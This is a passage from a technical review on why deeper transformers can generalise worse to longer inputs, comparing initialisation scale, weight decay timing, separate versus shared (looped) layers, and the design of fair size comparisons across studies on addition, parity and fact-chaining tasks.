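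Smaller starting weights are not always better, even in small models. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, used a task similar to that of Zhang and colleagues, with eight operations, each a random rearrangement of 16 symbols. Two-layer models were trained on 45 of the 64 possible pairs of operations and tested on the rest. With starting weights 1.1 times as large as the square-root rule gives, models from all 12 random seeds solved more than half of the test problems. At 0.5 times that scale, only 8 of 12 did. A difference this large in the counts would arise by chance about one time in eleven, but average accuracy also fell, from 97% to 64%.

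The two studies' results conflict over overlapping ranges of initial scale. At the width of 64 that Ali used, the smaller scale corresponds to a rate of about 0.67 and the larger one to about 0.48, so the earlier work would suggest the opposite result. The studies differ in many other ways, including the learning rate and the amount of training data (720 examples against 900,000). An initial scale that works in one set-up may not be best in another.

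Ali also showed how much the effect of depth can depend on a training setting. The experiment doubled the number of layers from two to four and changed only when weight decay was active. If it was active for just a quarter of the training, it was four times as strong, which kept the total the same. These are the average accuracies on unseen pairs:

| When weight decay was active | 2 layers | 4 layers |
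|---|---|---|
| Never | 15% | 11% |
| First quarter of training | 15% | 10% |
| A quarter in the middle of training | 85–93% | 46–54% |
| Throughout training | 91% | 15% |

Much of the generalisation lost by doubling the depth from two layers to four came from the weight decay schedule. The four-layer models scored 15% with weight decay throughout training and about 50% with weight decay only in the middle. They still scored well below the two-layer models, and their results varied more. Of the nine four-layer runs with weight decay only in the middle, four scored at least 65% and two scored below 20%.

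Each condition had only three seeds, which is few for results this variable. When Ali repeated the two-layer experiment with constant weight decay, average accuracy was 77% instead of 91%. The four-layer models also kept the learning rate and initial scale of the two-layer ones, so they might have improved further with better settings. Ali recommends retuning the settings when a model gets larger. The best time to apply weight decay also depends on the task. On modular arithmetic, models generalised about five times sooner with well-tuned constant weight decay than when it was active only part of the time.

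### What a fair comparison requires

Few comparisons of different sizes have tuned the training settings for each one.

| Study | Sizes | Tuning for each size |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 1 to 6 layers | None: same learning rate and number of steps |
| Ali | 2 and 4 layers | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters | Stopping point only, in the revised version |
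| Murty and colleagues | 2 to 10 layers | Three learning rates tried, same one best throughout |
| Hang and colleagues | 0.9 and 2.4 billion parameters | Initialisation rate lowered for the larger model |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 2 to 6 layers | Nine learning rates for each depth and initial scale |

A fair comparison of model sizes would search over learning rate, initial scale, weight decay and training length separately for each size. Barron and White gave all their models the same regularisation in one experiment, but the amount that suits a tiny model may be too little or too much for a large one. The search would also try the same number of combinations at every size, because the best of twenty attempts is usually better than the best of five.

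The researchers would then have to choose the best combination of settings, and in-distribution accuracy is often no guide. In one language test by Zhang and colleagues, models with small and large starting weights both scored above 99% in-distribution but differed clearly out-of-distribution. Choosing the settings on the final test would inflate the scores. For addition, a reasonable compromise would be to train on sums of up to 30 digits, choose the settings on 60-digit sums and report the results on 200-digit sums.

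The length of the sums used for tuning affects what the experiment can show. If researchers tune on 60-digit sums, they learn whether a large model can generalise as well as a small one when some longer problems are available for tuning. Tuning only on short sums shows whether it can do so without them. Surplus capacity could be harmless in the first case and harmful in the second.

After choosing the settings, the researchers should train new seeds and report all the results, since the seeds used in the search may have done well by chance. With four learning rates, three initial scales, three amounts of weight decay and five seeds for each combination, the search takes 180 runs per depth. Saving each model at regular intervals would let them compare training lengths without extra runs. Another 80 runs per depth with new seeds, enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60%,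 would bring the total for six depths to 1,560. That is feasible for small models, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 or more seeds for each model shape.

If the six-layer models caught up with the shallower ones after tuning, poor settings would have caused the original gap. But size could still matter if fewer combinations of settings worked at six layers than at one. The researchers should therefore also report the share of combinations that worked at each depth. A model that generalises with 2 of 36 combinations is harder to train than one that does so with 20, even if their best results are the same.

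## Whether separate layers or added computation cause the problem

An extra layer gives a transformer another computing step and another set of weights, so either could be the cause when a deeper model generalises less well. On the surplus-capacity view, the weights are responsible, because layers with separate weights can fit the training data in more ways. The extra steps might also hurt by themselves, for example if small errors build up from one step to the next. Extra width adds weights without adding steps, and it sometimes made success less likely in counting and sorting. Looped transformers add steps without adding weights, by applying the same layers repeatedly.

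### How a looped transformer works

Instead of using each layer once, a looped (or recurrent-depth) transformer has a short stack of layers, called a block, and uses it several times:

1. The model turns each token into a vector, as usual.
2. The block processes all the vectors.
3. The block's output becomes its next input. In some designs, the model also adds the original token vectors in every loop, which is called input injection and keeps the question available to later loops.
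4. After a certain number of loops, the model turns the final vectors into a prediction.

For example, a looped transformer could find the parity of 1101 by reading one bit per loop and switching its answer between "even" and "odd" at every 1. The running answers would be odd, even, even and odd. A string of 40 bits would need 40 loops but no new weights.

The effective depth is the number of layers in the block times the number of loops. At a width of 768, a layer has about 12 × 768² ≈ 7.1 million weights, which gives these totals:

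| Model | Weights in the layers | Layers applied |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, used once | 28 million | 4 |
| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 28 million | 24 |
| 24 separate layers | 170 million | 24 |

A difference between the first two models comes from the added computation, because they have the same weights. The last two do the same amount of computation, so a difference between them comes from giving every layer its own weights. The 24-layer model can still represent anything the looped one can, because its layers could be six identical copies of the four-layer block.

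A model can also share weights across only some of its layers. The language models in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) keep their first and last layers outside the loop. With 2, 4 and 8 loops, they have about 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width.

### Following chains of facts

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) compared looped and ordinary models of these sizes. The models learned facts and had to combine them without writing intermediate steps. For instance, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must first identify the performer as John Lennon.

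One experiment trained models on two-step questions built from 95% of a set of 40,000 artificial facts. The models saw the other 5% only as single facts, and the test questions combined facts from that 5%. An ordinary eight-layer model never got any of these questions right, however long it trained. A four-layer block looped twice, with half the weights and the same amount of computation, learned to answer many of them. Looping the block four times instead of twice reduced the training needed to converge from about 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000.

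The likely reason is where the models store the facts. An ordinary model looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones. If a fact is never used as the second step in training, nothing trains the later layers to store it. A looped model uses the same weights for both steps, so it has to learn each fact only once. Both models did the same amount of computation, so the comparison is good evidence that separate weights can hurt generalisation. But addition needs hardly any stored facts, so this may not explain failures on long sums.

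The second experiment tested longer chains. It used 200 entities and 10 relations, and each relation linked every entity to exactly one other. The models started with two-step questions and moved on to longer chains whenever they reached 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length. The researchers then tested the models on chains longer than any in training and allowed them to use extra loops. In a separate comparison, all the models trained on chains of up to 12 steps.

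| Loops in training | Longest chain learned | Longest chain solved with extra loops | The same, after training on up to 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 19 |

An ordinary four-layer model learned chains of only two or three steps. Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers, which use as much computation as 2, 4 and 6 loops, often learned longer chains. They still did worse than looped models with the same effective depth. None of the ordinary models could solve chains longer than those in their training data.

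The looped models also struggled on longer chains when they used only as many loops as in training. They succeeded when Kohli and colleagues gave them more loops, but only if they had used more than four in training. An ordinary model has separate layers and no block to repeat, so it could not get this extra computation. The ordinary models had also trained on shorter chains than the looped models, because each model moved on to longer chains only after mastering the current length. The experiment therefore shows that being able to compute for longer helps, but not that spare weights led the ordinary models to a shortcut.

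The benefit of looping also depended on the starting weights. The main experiments set some weights to zero so that the block initially left its input unchanged. With ordinary random starting weights, adding loops no longer improved the results consistently. Across five seeds of a model trained with five loops, the results ranged from no benefit from extra loops to solving longer chains.

### Adding long numbers with shared layers

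An earlier comparison, on addition, used the same amount of computation in training and testing. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on sums of up to 20 digits using their Abacus method, which is closely related to position coupling. All the models applied 16 layers, but they ranged from 16 separate layers with 122 million parameters to a single layer looped 16 times with 12 million.

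The best model looped through its eight layers twice and had 64 million parameters. On longer sums of up to 100 digits, it made half as many errors as the model with 16 separate layers. It also did better than ordinary eight-layer models, so both the extra computation and the shared weights seem to have helped.

However, sharing more weights did not keep improving the results. If the freedom of separate layers were the main problem, the single layer looped 16 times should have done best. The looped models were also trained differently, on a combination of the loss after all the loops and the loss after a smaller, random number of loops, which might itself explain part of their advantage. An ordinary model with Abacus already solved 92.9% of the longer sums, so there was little error left to remove. Input injection and looping together raised this to 99.1%.

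Sharing the same weights across all layers did help with weaker positional encodings. After training on sums of up to 40 digits with either FIRE or no positional encoding, a single layer looped 16 times did better on longer sums than ordinary models with about ten times as many parameters.

McLeish and colleagues also trained models with an effective depth of more than 16, and all of them were very accurate. The looped models with an effective depth of 32 did best, but the ordinary models also avoided the collapse that Cho and colleagues' six-layer result might lead one to expect. However, the two studies used different formats. McLeish and colleagues reversed all the numbers without padding them, and Cho and colleagues' one-layer models failed completely in that format. Sixteen layers may therefore provide less surplus capacity than they seem to.

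Results on sorting were mixed. The models were trained on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, then tested with both limits raised to 30. With input injection and an effective depth of eight, the looped model sorted 2.6% of the lists correctly and the ordinary model 3.8%. But the looped model found the smallest number in 68.5% of the lists, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary one. In the two-layer models of Gatmiry and colleagues, relying on the second layer likewise improved sorting but made the models worse at finding the smallest number. Even with the same amount of computation, whether separate layers do harm seems to depend on the task.

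### Using more loops for longer inputs

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, let the number of loops grow with the length of the input. They chose tasks that can be solved by repeating a short RASP-L program, such as parity, copying and binary addition. The training data specified the number of loops for each example but not the intermediate results. The model must give the right answer for a 10-bit string after 10 loops and for an 11-bit string after 11, so the easiest way to fit all the lengths is to learn a step that works in every loop.

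The looped models were trained on inputs of up to about 20 symbols and were nearly perfect on parity strings of more than 40. Ordinary models with 20 times as many layers as the looped block did much worse on long inputs. For addition, the ordinary model had 60 separate layers, while the looped model's block had three.

A third kind of model, which shared its weights but always used 20 loops, helps separate the two explanations. It did better than the ordinary model on addition, copying and multiplication, but worse than the model whose loops increased with input length. Sharing weights therefore seems to provide some of the benefit, and matching the computation to the input length provides more.

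Even this comparison is imperfect, because the model with varying loops predicted the whole answer at once, while the other two predicted one token at a time. When Fan and colleagues had fixed-loop models predict the whole answer too, the models with varying loops still generally did better. An ordinary deep model that predicted the whole answer had lower accuracy on addition even at the trained lengths. Its poor results on long sums may therefore come from the difficulty of training 60 layers rather than from a shortcut that fitted the training data.

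Looped models can fail on expressions deeper than those they trained on, even with the right number of loops. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), looped models trained on expressions nested one or two levels deep and received the correct depth of each expression at test time. Eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three positional encodings were at least 97% accurate at two levels. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 61% at three levels and never exceeded 48% at ten. Shared weights and enough loops make a general solution possible, but training may still find one that works only at the trained depths.

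Looped models can also succeed on long inputs without following every step. Kohli and colleagues first used a set of facts in which different chains often merged, before switching to relations that keep all the entities distinct. On the first set, models trained on up to 40 steps did well at 80. The researchers replaced internal activations with those from another question and found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations, so the models had not followed the whole chain.

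In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) found something similar in arithmetic. Each step multiplied a running number by an input, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by a fixed number *M*. If *M* is 50 and the input is 10, the result can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, so most of the information about the earlier steps no longer matters. Models of the kind Fan and colleagues used generalised to longer inputs for all five non-prime values of *M*, but for only one of the three primes (11, but not 19 or 29). For some non-prime values, the researchers could not find most of the earlier running numbers inside the model, even though its final answers were right.

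### When extra loops spoil the answer

More computation can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured the margin between each model's score for the right answer and its score for the closest rival. As the number of loops increased, this margin rose and then fell for every model and chain length. Varying the number of loops between two and eight during training slowed the decline. Stopping once the prediction was stable and its confidence was high also helped.

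In the models of Fan and colleagues, extra loops did not change the answer on addition and copying once the model had found it. On parity, the answer kept changing, so the model had to stop at the right loop.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain how this can happen in a simplified model that decides which nodes of a graph are connected. As in the models of Ye and colleagues, each loop triples the distance over which the model can link nodes. The output after *t* loops is a mixture of information about the graph and a constant that is the same for every pair of nodes. The information about the graph has the weight

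*γ*^((3^*t* − 1)/2),

where *γ* is a learned number that is usually slightly below 1. Suppose this weight is 0.99 after the three loops used in training. It falls to about 0.75 after six loops, 0.43 after seven and 0.08 after eight. The constant then dominates, and unconnected nodes start to look connected. A bias too small to matter in training can therefore ruin the answer later. In one experiment, a block trained with three loops on paths of four nodes solved paths of 16 nodes with six loops, but failed with too few or too many.

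Long inputs can also cause damage. Liang and colleagues studied a looped model that was trained on sequences of up to 12 tokens and kept its running result in one vector. On sequences of 30, it got only 5.5% of the steps from the 12th to the 19th right. When the researchers replaced that vector with the one the model produced from only the first 20 tokens, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. The model could still apply the rule, but its record of the running result had deteriorated. This is direct evidence that a model can fail on long inputs by carrying out a general method imprecisely, as Cho and colleagues' six-layer models may have done.

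Extra steps can make training harder even when the number of parameters stays the same, at least in the simplified graph models of Yang and colleagues. Models trained with up to four loops reached the best solution, but those trained with six or eight barely improved from the same starting weights, even though each loop count had its own learning rate. Starting with *γ* closer to 1 solved the problem.

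### Equal computation and equal parameters

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, made both comparisons on sums of up to 32 three-digit numbers. With 32 numbers, an ordinary two-layer model got 38.8% right. The same two layers looped six times got 99.5%, and 12 separate layers got 100%. Nearly all the improvement came from the added computation, and using separate weights did not reduce accuracy. But the test sums had no more numbers than the longest sums in training, so the experiment does not test length generalisation.

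They also trained language models that all applied 24 layers, some by repeating a smaller set of separate layers. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), compares the models' results on mathematical word problems. Models with 12, 8, 6 and 4 separate layers differed from the model with 24 by +5.0, −0.9, +0.5 and −4.5 percentage points. Removing weights did not steadily improve the results, perhaps because language models also need weights to store knowledge.

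In another experiment, Saunshi and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters that layers are free to have different weights. They kept all 24 layers, and so the same number of parameters and amount of computation, but added a term to the training objective that pushed successive groups of four layers to have similar weights. Accuracy on the word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, and the model predicted ordinary text just as well. With groups of 6, 8 or 12 layers, accuracy was between 31.0% and 32.8%. This suggests that accuracy depends on how training uses the parameters rather than on how many there are. However, the test problems were not longer versions of the training data.

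Smaller blocks may also succeed for other reasons. In *Less is More* (2025), replacing a looped block of four layers with one of two layers raised accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 79.5% to 87.4%, with about the same amount of computation. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting on too little data. Overfitting of this kind would not explain failures when models train on millions of sums. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) found that a looped model did better on sequences longer than those in training, and proposes that looping leads training to flatter solutions. If so, shared weights would help by changing the path of training as well as ruling out some shortcuts.

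The same comparisons could help explain the drop that Cho and colleagues saw at six layers. They still need a model that loops one layer six times, which would have as many weights as the one-layer model but do as much computation as the six-layer one. The model would have to use six loops for sums of every length, in both training and testing, so that it gets no extra computation on long sums.

| Result on long sums | Likely cause of the six-layer drop |
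|---|---|
| Looped model does as well as one layer | Separate weights |
| Looped model does as badly as six layers | Added steps |
| Looped model falls in between | Both |

A looped model with six steps cannot match the six-layer model in both parameters and computation. A single layer about 2.4 times as wide (the square root of 6) can match both, apart from the computation of attention scores, but it has only one step. If this wide layer generalised well, the number of parameters alone could not explain the six-layer model's drop. Six separate layers trained to have similar weights would match the original in parameters, computation and steps. If they did better, the likely cause of the drop would be the original layers' freedom to differ.

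Each of these models would also need its own training settings. In a looped model, the updates from all six loops add up in the same weights, so a learning rate that suits separate layers may be too high.
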